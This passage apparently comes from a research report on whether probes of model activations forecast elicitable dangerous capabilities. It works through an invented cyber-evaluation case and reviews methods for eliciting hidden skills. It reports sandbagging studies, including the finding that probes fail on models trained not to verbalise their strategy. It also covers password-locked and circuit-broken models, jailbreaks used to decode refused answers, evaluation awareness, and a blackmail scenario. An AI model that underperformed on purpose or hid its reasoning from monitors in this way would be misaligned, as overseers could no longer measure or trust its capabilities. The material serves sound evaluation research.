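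The usual safeguard is to test on data from a source that supplied no training examples. This data has to be constructed carefully. Maruyama and Pace again found high early scores on a test set where only the harmless prompts were paraphrased, because the directions could separate the two classes by the new sentence structure. In the invented case, the probing team could train on repairs from some projects and test on flaws that other researchers found in unrelated ones, with an untrained copy of the model as a baseline.

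Leaked cues matter particularly for sandbagging, because behaviour alone rarely distinguishes it from inability and a reliable probe would be valuable. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as the instructions at the start of the conversation or the model's own written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

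An AUROC of 0.51 is barely better than chance. The specially trained models may differ from the others in more than the missing words, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. Still, a model that underperforms strategically has a reason not to write its strategy down, and these probes were nearly useless on models that did not write theirs down.

### Why the amount of information settles little

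Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a more basic objection. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property T and activations R, it is

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known.

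A language model computes its activations R from the input S, with no other source of information about the property T. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, therefore implies that I(T;R) cannot exceed I(T;S). The two quantities are equal if different inputs always produce different activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption. For example, a program's source code determines whether it contains a flaw. Under this assumption, a model's activations in this sense hold exactly as much information about the flaw as the code does, even if the model has learned nothing about security.

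This also explains the high scores of untrained networks. Random weights scramble the input but may preserve all the information in it, and a powerful enough probe can undo the scrambling. Showing that activations contain information about flaws is therefore a weak result. Researchers learn more by showing that the model has arranged the information so that a simple method can extract it.

Contrary to Hewitt and Liang, Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex it is, because any probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. That is right for estimating the amount of information, but the amount is already known to be no more than the input provides. They themselves call for a formal definition of how easily information can be extracted, and Voita and Titov's message length is one candidate.

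Ease of extraction is the more useful quantity for a forecaster, because elicitation effort is always limited. But it is only an indirect guide, since a probe learns from thousands of labelled samples and the model's later layers may not be able to use what it extracts. The probing team should also train a classifier directly on the program text. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the model's internal representations make the flaws little easier to find than the text itself does.

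### Encoded, used and acted upon

A claim that a model encodes a property needs support from a probe that beats suitable controls. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) provide a fairly careful example in *Structured but Silent*. They trained probes to sort users' requests into eight classes, based on three yes-or-no properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether fulfilling it would change something in the world, as booking a flight does. They recorded activations from four open models just before each began its reply, then trained the probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others.

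The probes got all three answers right for 92.5–94.8% of the test requests, compared with 83–86% for classifiers that used only the text. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, these shares fell to 58–62% for the probes and 36–39% for the text classifiers. One such request mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need to check live inventory, but the request already includes the number needed to answer it. The probes evidently picked up more than the wording, though misleading wording still made them much less accurate.

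When Choo and colleagues described the classes to the same models in a prompt with four worked examples, the models classified only 54–69% of the requests correctly. The probes may have done better because each had 1,600 labelled examples, so the gap does not establish that the models represented the right class but could not report it. The researchers acknowledge that other prompts or further training might narrow the gap. They did not test whether the models use the information found by the probes to choose tools. The labels also describe what a request requires, not whether the model could carry it out.

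To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on it. If d is a direction of length one and h is the list of activations, they can remove the component along d by replacing h with h − (h·d)d, or steer the model by replacing h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. If removing d makes the model worse at judging code, and removing a random direction doesn't, the model probably relies on d to judge code. Steering is weaker evidence that the model normally uses d, because a large enough α may change the output even if the model ordinarily ignores that direction. Removal can also mislead, since other layers may restore what was taken out.

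The invented model already scores zero on the 30 cyber tasks, so removing its representation of flaws cannot lower the score. To test removal, the team would need an easier task at which the model sometimes succeeds, such as picking the flawed function out of several. Steering could raise the score above zero, just as Park and colleagues' adjustments produced blue circles that ordinary prompts did not. It would then count as elicitation as well as evidence about the representation.

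Inferring successful action from a probe is even harder. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tried three ways of predicting harmful behaviour from internal states, each on a different model. All three failed an important check.

In a coding model with 32 billion weights, one direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original (AUROC 1.000). Yet in 342 cases where the model continued along an unsafe course, the score along that direction never crossed the alarm threshold. Another test started a smaller Llama model's reply with unsafe text and probed the activations at the last token before the model took over. Probes could identify the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing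 the more common outcome. In five of the six combinations, training on one subject area brought no benefit in another.

The remaining experiment used directions for emotions in Google's Gemma 3 model, in a scenario where the model could attempt blackmail. The model's internal states were indistinguishable before two versions of the scenario diverged, so no probe used before then could have predicted a difference caused by later text. Steering with the emotion directions changed behaviour, but the effect looked less specific to emotion once Fomin and colleagues compared it with steering towards unrelated subjects such as cats and the weather. These experiments concern models' tendencies rather than their capabilities, but they are relevant here because a probe for capability could also respond to the subject of a task instead of the model's chance of completing it.

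Researchers can label activations by outcome instead. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) trains probes on the last token of a programming request to predict whether the model's code will work, and whether it will both work and be secure. This comes closer to measuring skill, but the invented team cannot train such a probe on the 30 cyber tasks, because every attempt failed, leaving no examples of success. The team could train the probe on easier tasks, but would then have to assume that whatever predicts success on those tasks also predicts it on the harder ones.

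### Recognising a cyber request

Google's cyber probes show that a probe can be accurate without measuring a model's skill. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyber attack. The probes were meant to catch misuse with little extra computation, since they read activations the model already computes. Security experts labelled short attack requests and harmless questions that resemble them, such as how a well-known data breach happened.

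These labels describe the request, and nothing in the training data records whether Gemini could carry out the attack. A probe might work equally well on a model that had never produced a working exploit, because recognising a request for an exploit takes much less skill than writing one. Finding such a probe in the invented team's model should therefore hardly change the forecast about the three engineers. The team's actual probe is more relevant because it detects flaws in code, and finding them is one of the skills an attacker needs.

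A poor probe result can be equally misleading. The simplest Gemini probe, which averages a linear score over all tokens, missed 13.7% of short attack requests. It missed 99.1% of attack requests hidden among large amounts of program code, because a short request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments uses the highest-scoring stretch of text instead. It missed only 3.0% of the hidden requests, although it too had trained only on shorter inputs, so the activations did contain the information that the averaging had obscured. If the invented team's probe had found no sign of security flaws, the team would have needed to try other layers and other ways of combining tokens before concluding that the model did not represent them.

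## Whether internal representations predict what can be elicited

Suppose the team in the invented case repeats its probe with proper controls, and the model still seems to represent security flaws. Someone could then argue that the evaluation's score of zero understates what the model can do, and that the three engineers with $50,000 could elicit the capability. The argument has three premises: the model encodes information about flaws, the cyber tasks require that information, and a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, can get the model to use that information in its output.

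A task that requires a piece of information can also require much else, so the conclusion follows from these premises only if we also assume that the model already has the other skills the task demands, or that the same modest intervention would supply them. This assumption is easy to accept if the task is to label functions as flawed or safe, but much harder to accept if the task is to carry out an intrusion.

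### The case for the inference and the case against

The best argument for the inference is that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. Fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that computation. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, cite the "superficial alignment hypothesis", according to which a model learns all its knowledge in pre-training and later training mostly changes its style. If the hypothesis is right, a model that represents security flaws has already been through the training that takes the most computation, and engineers need only fine-tune it to elicit the capability.

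The strongest objection to this evidence is that such representations may be common. Any model trained on large amounts of code probably carries some information about flaws in code, including many models that nobody could get to break into anything. A forecaster therefore needs a likelihood ratio for the probe's result, as for the null result itself. If the probe would succeed on, say, 90% of the models from which the engineers could elicit the capability and on 60% of the others, the ratio for a success is 1.5. A forecaster who had put the chance that the engineers could elicit the capability at 20% should then raise it only to about 27%.

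To estimate the two rates, researchers would have to probe a set of models and then try hard to elicit the capability from each.

### Predicting fine-tuned scores from probes

An older study of small language models came close to that design. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) trained probes on 25 models to detect seven properties of a sentence, such as its tense or whether two adjacent words had been swapped. They did this at all 12 layers, which gave 84 accuracies per model. They also fine-tuned every model on six yes-or-no language tasks, including whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing.

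Zhu and colleagues then fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's fine-tuned score from a few of its probe accuracies. With only 25 models, even random numbers can fit the scores fairly well, so they compared the regression's typical error with the error from using random features. For example, if the error were 5 points with random features and 2 points with probe accuracies, the reduction would be 60%. Using the best three probe accuracies for each task reduced the error by 42% to 81%.

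These figures are probably too favourable. For each task, the researchers tried all 95,284 combinations of three probe accuracies and reported the best. With so many combinations and so few models, some will fit well by luck. The researchers describe no comparable search among the random features.

Twenty of the 25 models were also damaged copies of four others, made by training the originals further on scrambled Wikipedia text for between 500 and 6,000 steps. Such damage can lower a model's probe accuracies and its fine-tuned scores together, so the regression may partly measure how damaged a model is. Zhu and colleagues checked whether they could tell from the probe results which original a copy came from. The best combination identified the original in only 8% of cases, while always guessing "RoBERTa", one of the originals, would have been right 24% of the time. The regression therefore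 probably doesn't just reflect differences between model families, but damage could still explain why probe accuracies and fine-tuned scores fall together.

The study also shows why a single probe accuracy is hard to interpret. The layers with the most accurate probes were not necessarily those that best predicted fine-tuned scores. Probes for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural predicted scores on one task about 20% worse than random features. The invented team has one accurate probe on one model and no regression to convert its accuracy into an expected score. The developer could build that regression by probing its earlier models, fine-tuning each on security exercises and fitting the relationship. It would probably have fewer models than Zhu and colleagues, and it would be extrapolating from yes-or-no questions, where guessing earns a substantial score, to tasks where guessing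 earns nothing.

The method is attractive because it takes much less computing time than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the six tasks took about 30 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), while running all the probes took 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 hours on an ordinary processor.

Newer work uses probes to predict whether a language model will succeed at a task. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a linear probe on the activations a model computes before it starts to answer, to predict whether the answer will be right. It compares this probe with classifiers that use only the prompt's length or its word frequencies. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) aims to replace repeated testing of a model during training with a small network that estimates the probability of success from activations in several layers.

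Both methods predict the performance a model shows, not the performance someone could elicit. On the invented model, a perfect probe of this kind would predict the failures on all 30 tasks that the developer already knows about. To forecast elicitation, the team would have to change the labels. It could record the original model's activations on 300 easier tasks, fine-tune the model on other material, and label each task by whether the fine-tuned model solves it. A probe trained on those activations and labels would predict which tasks the model can solve after fine-tuning.

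### Which information fine-tuning uses

Even if a model encodes the right information, fine-tuning may lead it to rely on something else. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example from BERT, an older language model. Probes of BERT's activations can recover who did what to whom in a sentence with over 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning on judging whether one sentence implies another, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of the examples with this kind of overlap had the label "implies", so the shortcut usually worked.

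Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities determine whether a fine-tuned model uses the intended feature or the shortcut. One is how easily a classifier can extract each feature, measured by the message length that Voita and Titov introduced. The other is the share of training examples in which the shortcut appears without the intended feature and so gives the wrong answer. They define relative extractability as

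L(shortcut) / L(intended feature)

where L is the message length. A high value means that the intended feature is comparatively easy to extract, so the model should need fewer counterexamples before it drops the shortcut.

Lovering and colleagues first tested this hypothesis on a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the number 2 appeared. When the intended feature was whether the number 1 appeared, the two were about equally easy to extract, with message lengths of 0.29 kilobits for the intended feature and 0.36 for the shortcut. The network then learned the intended rule even when only 0.1% of its training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the intended feature was whether the first number equalled the last, its message length was about 398 kilobits, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted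 the shortcut. On grammar tasks with language models, including BERT and GPT-2, the researchers report statistically significant correlations that also support the hypothesis.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to training by reward. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) argues that probing should measure this bias, meaning how much a representation favours learning a particular task.

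These results support part of the inference. If a model encodes information in an easily extracted form, fine-tuning it to use that information takes less data. But the outcome also depends on what else in the fine-tuning data predicts the right answer. If the engineers' worked solutions come from practice systems in which the flaw is usually in a function with a telltale name, the model may learn to rely on the name and fail on new tasks, even though its activations represent the flaw itself.

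There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. First, Lovering and colleagues measured message length by training a classifier with none of its weights fixed, which is already a form of fine-tuning. Their result is therefore less surprising than it would be if a linear probe on fixed activations had predicted what fine-tuning does. Second, they note in a later summary that they had not established a causal relationship, which would require making a feature easier to extract and then testing whether fine-tuning uses it more.

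### A genome model trained without viral data

The most direct evidence comes from tests of Evo 2, a genome model that learns to predict the next letter in a genetic sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Its developers left eukaryotic viruses, the group that includes the viruses that infect people, out of its training data to make it less useful for designing pathogens. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this filtering worked. Its framework, BioRiskEval, compares the model's outputs, its outputs after fine-tuning, and probes on its activations.

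In one test, Wei and colleagues used laboratory measurements of how thousands of mutations affect various viral proteins. They ranked the same mutations by the probability Evo 2 gives each mutated sequence, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is near 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. They ignored the correlation's sign. The original model averaged 0.034, so its outputs contained almost no useful information about these effects. Other researchers had reported its low score as evidence that Evo 2 knows little about mutations in human viruses.

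Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on viral sequences, without any measurements of what mutations do. After about 29 GPU hours, the correlation rose to 0.164, close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

To build the probe, they fitted a linear regression from the original Evo 2's activations to the laboratory measurements, using 400 mutations from each of 14 experiments. The probe's correlation on the remaining mutations was 0.159 when they chose the layer by its results on a separate validation set, and 0.151 when they chose it by its error on the training data. Both correlations are comparable to ESM 2's. Further fine-tuning on viral sequences greatly improved the model's outputs but barely changed the probe's score.

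| Method on the mutation test | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Evo 2, original outputs | 0.034 |
| Evo 2, outputs after fine-tuning on viral sequences | 0.164 |
| Evo 2, probe on original activations, layer chosen on validation data | 0.159 |
| Evo 2, probe on original activations, layer chosen by training error | 0.151 |

As the inference predicts, the original model's activations already carried the information but its outputs did not, and a modest amount of fine-tuning brought the outputs up to the level of the probe. An evaluator who probed the original model could have correctly forecast that fine-tuning would raise the score to about 0.16.

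The match may still be partly a coincidence. The probe learned from 5,600 labelled measurements, according to the paper's main text (an appendix gives 7,384), while the fine-tuned model learned from unlabelled sequences. Two methods can reach the same correlation by ranking different mutations correctly. Wei and colleagues could test this by averaging the two methods' predictions. If the average ranks mutations much better than either method alone, the probe and the fine-tuned model are using different information.

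The control also indicates that Evo 2 contributes less to the probe's success than the headline figure suggests. Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model not trained on genetic sequences. The Evo 2 probe did 52.8% better, which puts the best Llama probe's correlation at roughly 0.10, about two-thirds as high. Much of the Evo 2 probe's success may therefore come from its labels and from regularities in the sequences that almost any large network preserves. They also trained and tested the probe on mutations from the same 14 experiments, so the result does not show that it would work on viruses outside those experiments.

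All of these correlations are small. If both rankings came from normally distributed quantities, a correlation of 0.16 would mean ordering about 55% of random pairs of mutations correctly, compared with 51% for the original outputs and 50% for guessing. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and conclude that malicious users could not readily exploit the model's current abilities.

In a second test, Wei and colleagues trained probes to predict how lethal influenza strains are in mice, using 37 strains for training and 332 for testing. The best layer reached a correlation of 0.46, which was higher than in the first test and 77% better than the best layer of Llama. Fine-tuning on influenza sequences raised the maximum by only 5%. The 0.46 figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because there were so few training examples and it is the best result from many layers. Closely related strains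 may also have similar effects, so the probe could do fairly well by recognising a strain's relatives. Wei and colleagues discuss earlier evidence that differences between genomes can inflate such scores, but argue that this evidence does not directly apply to their test.

In their third test, they fine-tuned Evo 2 on some viruses and measured its perplexity on others. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a sequence. When they held out one species and trained on its close relatives in the same genus, the model's perplexity on the held-out species fell within 50 steps, or less than one GPU hour, to the level of harmless sequences from its original training.

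Transfer was much weaker when they held out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family. In one family, 1,000 training steps reduced average perplexity by about 20%, but perplexity stayed higher than for harmless sequences. In the other, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement. Whether a small intervention is enough therefore depends on how closely the training material resembles the target. For the engineers in the forecast, worked solutions for one kind of software flaw might help with variants of that flaw but do little for another kind.

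Improvement on one of the three tests also does not imply improvement on the others. Fine-tuning on influenza sequences quickly lowered the model's perplexity on them but had little effect on how well probes could predict lethality, so fluency in the domain was a poor guide to the information that mattered for the dangerous task. In the cyber case, an evaluator should be equally careful about treating a model's fluency in writing code as a measure of how well it represents security flaws.

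### When the probe is the capability

BioRiskEval supports the inference more strongly than a cyber probe could, because the tasks it tests are predictions. Its mutation probe outputs the ranking a misuser would want, so nobody has to get that information into the model's own output. Anyone with the weights and a few thousand labelled measurements can fit such a probe. When the task is a prediction, the probe's score on fresh data is a lower bound on the elicitation limit, the best performance obtainable within a stated budget, as long as the budget covers the labels.

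A probe for security flaws predicts only whether code is vulnerable, but the hypothetical model's tasks require it to successfully break into a system, which takes a long series of further steps.

The prediction might still help an attacker choose where to look. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which 10 have a flaw. An attacker who reads them in random order will read, on average, about 495 safe functions before reaching a given flawed one. Sorting them with a probe whose AUROC is 0.65, the value that Melo and colleagues obtained for isolated code, reduces that number to about 350, but the attacker must still recognise the flaw and exploit it. At an AUROC of 0.95, the number would fall to about 50, and the probe would be useful even if the model never wrote an exploit.

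A team that finds a strong probe should identify which parts of the assumed attack are prediction tasks, such as ranking mutations in a biological attack. For these parts, it can treat the probe as an elicitation method and report its score directly. The probe is only indirect evidence about the other parts, such as making a virus in a laboratory.

### Skills that prompts do not bring out

In the image generators that Park and colleagues studied, a small intervention was enough to elicit a skill before ordinary prompts could. Direct changes to the models' internal numbers produced small blue circles earlier in training than ordinary prompts did. Park and colleagues also took partly trained versions of a model and replaced the component that processes the prompt with the one from the fully trained model. In runs where the fully trained model responded to ordinary prompts, the partly trained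 versions could then draw small blue circles from about the training step at which the direct changes began to work. Later training apparently did little more than connect the prompt to a skill the model already had.

They found a similar gap with photographs of faces. Prompts for women wearing hats, a combination missing from the training data, never worked reliably in 2 million training steps, but interventions on the internal representations did produce such images. With the coloured shapes, no method worked until a particular point in training, after which both prompting with exaggerated colour values and changing the internal numbers succeeded. This suggests that the interventions could only bring out skills the model had already learned.

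These models had already learned to draw blue circles and small circles separately, but not to combine the two. The researchers could therefore get small blue circles by pushing along directions they already knew. The hypothetical language model, by contrast, has never completed an intrusion, and a direction that separates flawed code from safe code does not represent how to exploit the flaws.

### Answers that a model refuses to give

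Internal evidence looks most promising for null results caused by refusal, because the model may have the answer but decline to state it. Shrivastava and Holtzman asked three small open models questions that they usually refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a given occupation. They used jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, to obtain numerical answers. They then gave each model a harmless sentence that named only the occupation, and trained linear probes on its activations to predict the jailbroken answers.

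For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Correlations for the two smaller models were noticeably lower, though many were still around 0.6. Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models, the versions before any training to refuse. Some of these probes worked on the refusing versions nearly as well as probes trained on those versions, which suggests that the training to refuse left part of the representation in place. The probes transferred poorly for other subjects, including political figures and invented names.

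The probe's labels were the models' own answers, which may be false, and many of the questions have no reliable true answer. The study shows that activations can predict what a model would answer if it stopped refusing. It does not show whether those answers are correct, which determines whether a hidden answer about a dangerous subject would help anyone.

The study included only successful jailbreaks, because a failed one gave the researchers no number to predict. The probes show that refused information is often present when a jailbreak can elicit it, but a forecaster cannot learn from the study how often a probe would find information that no jailbreak elicits. Probes also worked better on activations recorded during the jailbreak prompt than on those from the harmless sentence. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the models may have made up some answers in response to the jailbreak.

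If the helpful-only version of the invented model also scores zero on the 30 tasks, refusal probably didn't cause the original model's zero score, so decoding knowledge the model refuses to share adds little to the forecast.

### A representation that outlasts the answer

A model sometimes classifies inputs less accurately even though its activations still separate the classes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether open models can tell a test from ordinary use. Gemma 2 9B did so correctly for 57.5% of a set of prompts. Its accuracy fell to between 33.8% and 51.0% when the researchers added text to the prompts in three ways. A probe of its activations, trained only on the original prompts, still separated tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every version. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the added text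 destroyed the model's answer but left the representation intact.

The details suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the model accepted what the added text told it. Two of the three versions began by telling the model that it was an AI undergoing testing. In the version with the lowest accuracy, the score on prompts from ordinary use fell by 52.5 percentage points, while the score on test prompts rose by 5, as would happen if the model accepted that statement. The added text had changed what a sensible answer was, but the researchers scored the model and the probe against the original labels.

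The high AUROC also depended on the type of probe. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the two classes' average activations, stayed near chance on the same prompts. Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence that the successful probe had not benefited from leaked test items. However, a team that tried only the simpler probe would have reported no representation. On a different data set, designed to separate a prompt's format from its purpose, the simpler probes reached an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer of each of ten Gemma models.

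Across the collection of models, the strength of the internal signal did not correlate significantly with how well a model told tests from ordinary conversations (−0.11). The two measures came from different data sets, which may have weakened the relationship. Still, ranking these models by their probes would not have predicted their ranking by behaviour.

In the other experiment, Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once along the direction that separates tests from ordinary use. This changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, while steering along random directions did not. But the model became worse at telling tests from ordinary conversations, with its AUROC falling from 0.676 to 0.552. An intervention can therefore show that a representation influences behaviour without eliciting more skill. For example, if the invented team steers its model along the direction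 for flawed code and the model starts to call every function vulnerable, the team has changed the model's answers without eliciting any skill at finding flaws.

Training can make a behaviour less common while making the information behind it easier to extract from the model's activations. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports this effect for methods that stop language models from relying on shortcuts such as word overlap. Training a model to stop showing a dangerous skill may therefore not make the underlying information harder to reach.

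### What a missing representation would show

If the cyber tasks require information about flaws, a probe's failure to find that information should be stronger evidence than its success. With the invented success rates of 90% and 60%, the probe fails on 10% of the models from which engineers could elicit the capability and on 40% of the others. A failed probe therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which should lower a 20% forecast to about 6%. A successful probe would raise it only to 27%.

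However, probes can miss representations, which weakens a negative result much more than a positive one. Suppose the team's method misses a third of the representations it should find. The success rates become 60% and 40%, and the ratio for a successful probe stays at 1.5. The ratio for a failed probe rises from 0.25 to 0.67, so the forecast drops only to about 14%.

A probe can miss information that a model represents because of an ordinary choice of method. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) probed three older language models for whether the order of two clauses had been reversed. RoBERTa did much worse than the other two when they used only the first token's activations, but best when they averaged over all the tokens. The choice of layer can matter as much. In Evo 2, probes for influenza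 lethality became much less accurate after layer 28, so a team that examined only the last few layers would have found little.

How information is spread over tokens also complicates comparisons before and after fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In the upper layers, probes for swapped words then improved by an average of 5.35 percentage points when they used the first token's activations, but by only 1.74 points when they used activations averaged over tokens. This suggests that fine-tuning had mostly moved existing information to the first token. If the invented team's probe improves after fine-tuning, the model may have learned something about flaws, or existing information may only have moved to the tokens the probe uses.

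Even if a probe correctly shows that a model does not represent the flaws in a piece of code, the model might still be able to find them. A probe usually tests the activations from a single reading of the code. With a good scaffold, the model could run the program, read the crash report and work out the flaw over several steps, none of which would appear in the activations from its first reading. Fine-tuning could also teach the model to recognise the flaws, although the weak transfer between groups of viruses in BioRiskEval suggests that this may require training material close to the target.

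Before giving weight to a failed probe, the team should therefore run the same method on a positive control, here a model that reliably finds the kind of flaw in the 30 tasks. If the probe succeeds on the control at several layers, its failure on the invented model is a reason to lower the forecast, mainly for attackers who would use the model without tools or much further training. If the probe also fails on the control, the forecast should not change.

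## Bringing out a capability, and testing whether the method works

A probe can suggest that a capability is within the model's reach, but the evaluators in the invented case will not know for sure until they get the model to solve some tasks. Several methods are available to them, which differ in the access and data they need and in the failures they can fix.

### From prompts to further training

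Improving the prompt takes fewer resources than any other method. Evaluators only need to be able to send text to the model, though it helps to put a few worked examples before the task, which is called few-shot prompting. Some interfaces also let them write the first words of the reply and have the model continue, which is called prefilling. Prompting can help if the model misunderstood the task or answered in the wrong format, and it sometimes gets past a refusal. It can't give the model much new skill beyond what a few examples can teach.

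A helpful-only model takes more effort to obtain. Outside evaluators have to get one from the developer, or get the weights and train the model not to refuse, using examples of compliant answers. They can then use the same model to test for every dangerous capability. However, removing refusals may not fix other kinds of underperformance. In their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's performance improved, and scores on most tasks dropped.

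To change a model's activations, researchers need access to its internals and, usually, examples of it behaving in two different ways, which they use to work out what to change. The method can help when the model has a skill that its ordinary processing suppresses or fails to trigger, as in Park and colleagues' image generators. It is unlikely to add a skill, because it does not change the weights.

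Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce correct demonstrations. Evaluators need access to the model's weights or the developer's fine-tuning service, and someone has to produce the demonstrations. The method can reduce refusals, correct formatting errors and recover suppressed skills, and with enough data it can also teach new skills.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Evaluators need a reliable grader, a lot of computation and a model that sometimes succeeds, but they don't need demonstrations. The invented model fails all 30 tasks, so every attempt would earn the same score and training would have nothing to reinforce. The evaluators would have to start with easier tasks or give credit for partial progress.

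### Models with a known hidden capability

If all of these methods fail, either the model lacks the capability or the methods were too weak. Researchers therefore test elicitation methods on models whose hidden capability they know, such as password-locked models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform like a much weaker model unless given a password. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Each model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

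On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own level with the password. More demonstrations did not bring them up to that level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a published evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic tested for cyber and weapons skills by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

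Fine-tuning on one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest. So in the invented case, general programming exercises might fail to bring out a hidden skill at intrusion.

How well reinforcement learning worked depended on how the locked model performed before training. It recovered most of the hidden coding performance when the locked model already wrote some correct programs. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and rarely found a correct solution. A model locked to produce random text did not improve at all.

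*The Elicitation Game* compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, a new type designed to be harder to elicit. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability of both types, but steering did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Offensive cyber tasks resemble the coding task more than the multiple-choice questions, so if prompting alone fails to reveal an offensive cyber capability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

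### Newer ways of changing activations

Steering may have failed because it only adds a fixed amount to the activations h along a direction d. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, instead replace h with

h − (h·d)d + td

This sets the value along d to t, the average when the model performs honestly.

In a small Qwen model, the average value along one such direction was −28 when the model hid its skill and 68 when it showed it. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the value to zero, 29% of the way, recovered only 26% of the lost performance. Le and colleagues argue that ordinary steering also fails because it doesn't push the activations past the threshold.

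The method recovered 94–101% of the difference between hidden and honest accuracy on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It recovered 99% and 94% on two of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a third. It worked on three models specialised in code, was unreliable on a general one and failed on a circuit-broken model.

The method needs activations from a model that is performing honestly, though two to five pairs of honest and underperforming examples can be enough. Nobody has yet seen the invented model solve a cyber task, so its evaluators would have to guess which conditions produce honest performance. They couldn't reuse a direction from just any locked model either, because Le and colleagues found that the directions depend on how researchers induced the underperformance. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking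 Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) adds that anyone with the access needed for such edits could also use supervised fine-tuning, which already works on these models.

Another approach switches off parts of the model. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They gave four models the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with instructions and an incentive to answer wrongly. For each condition, they measured which heads' outputs varied together. They then picked the heads that lost the most connections within their group and set those heads' outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt.

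The researchers grouped the heads in four ways, which gave 16 comparisons across the four models. In all 16, switching off the chosen heads recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads did on average, even when the random heads came from the same layers. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. The benefit varied a lot when they combined the method with prompting. On MMLU, adding the method raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 20.0% to 47.1% with few-shot prompts, but Qwen3 32B's only from 67.8% to 68.0% with prefilled replies.

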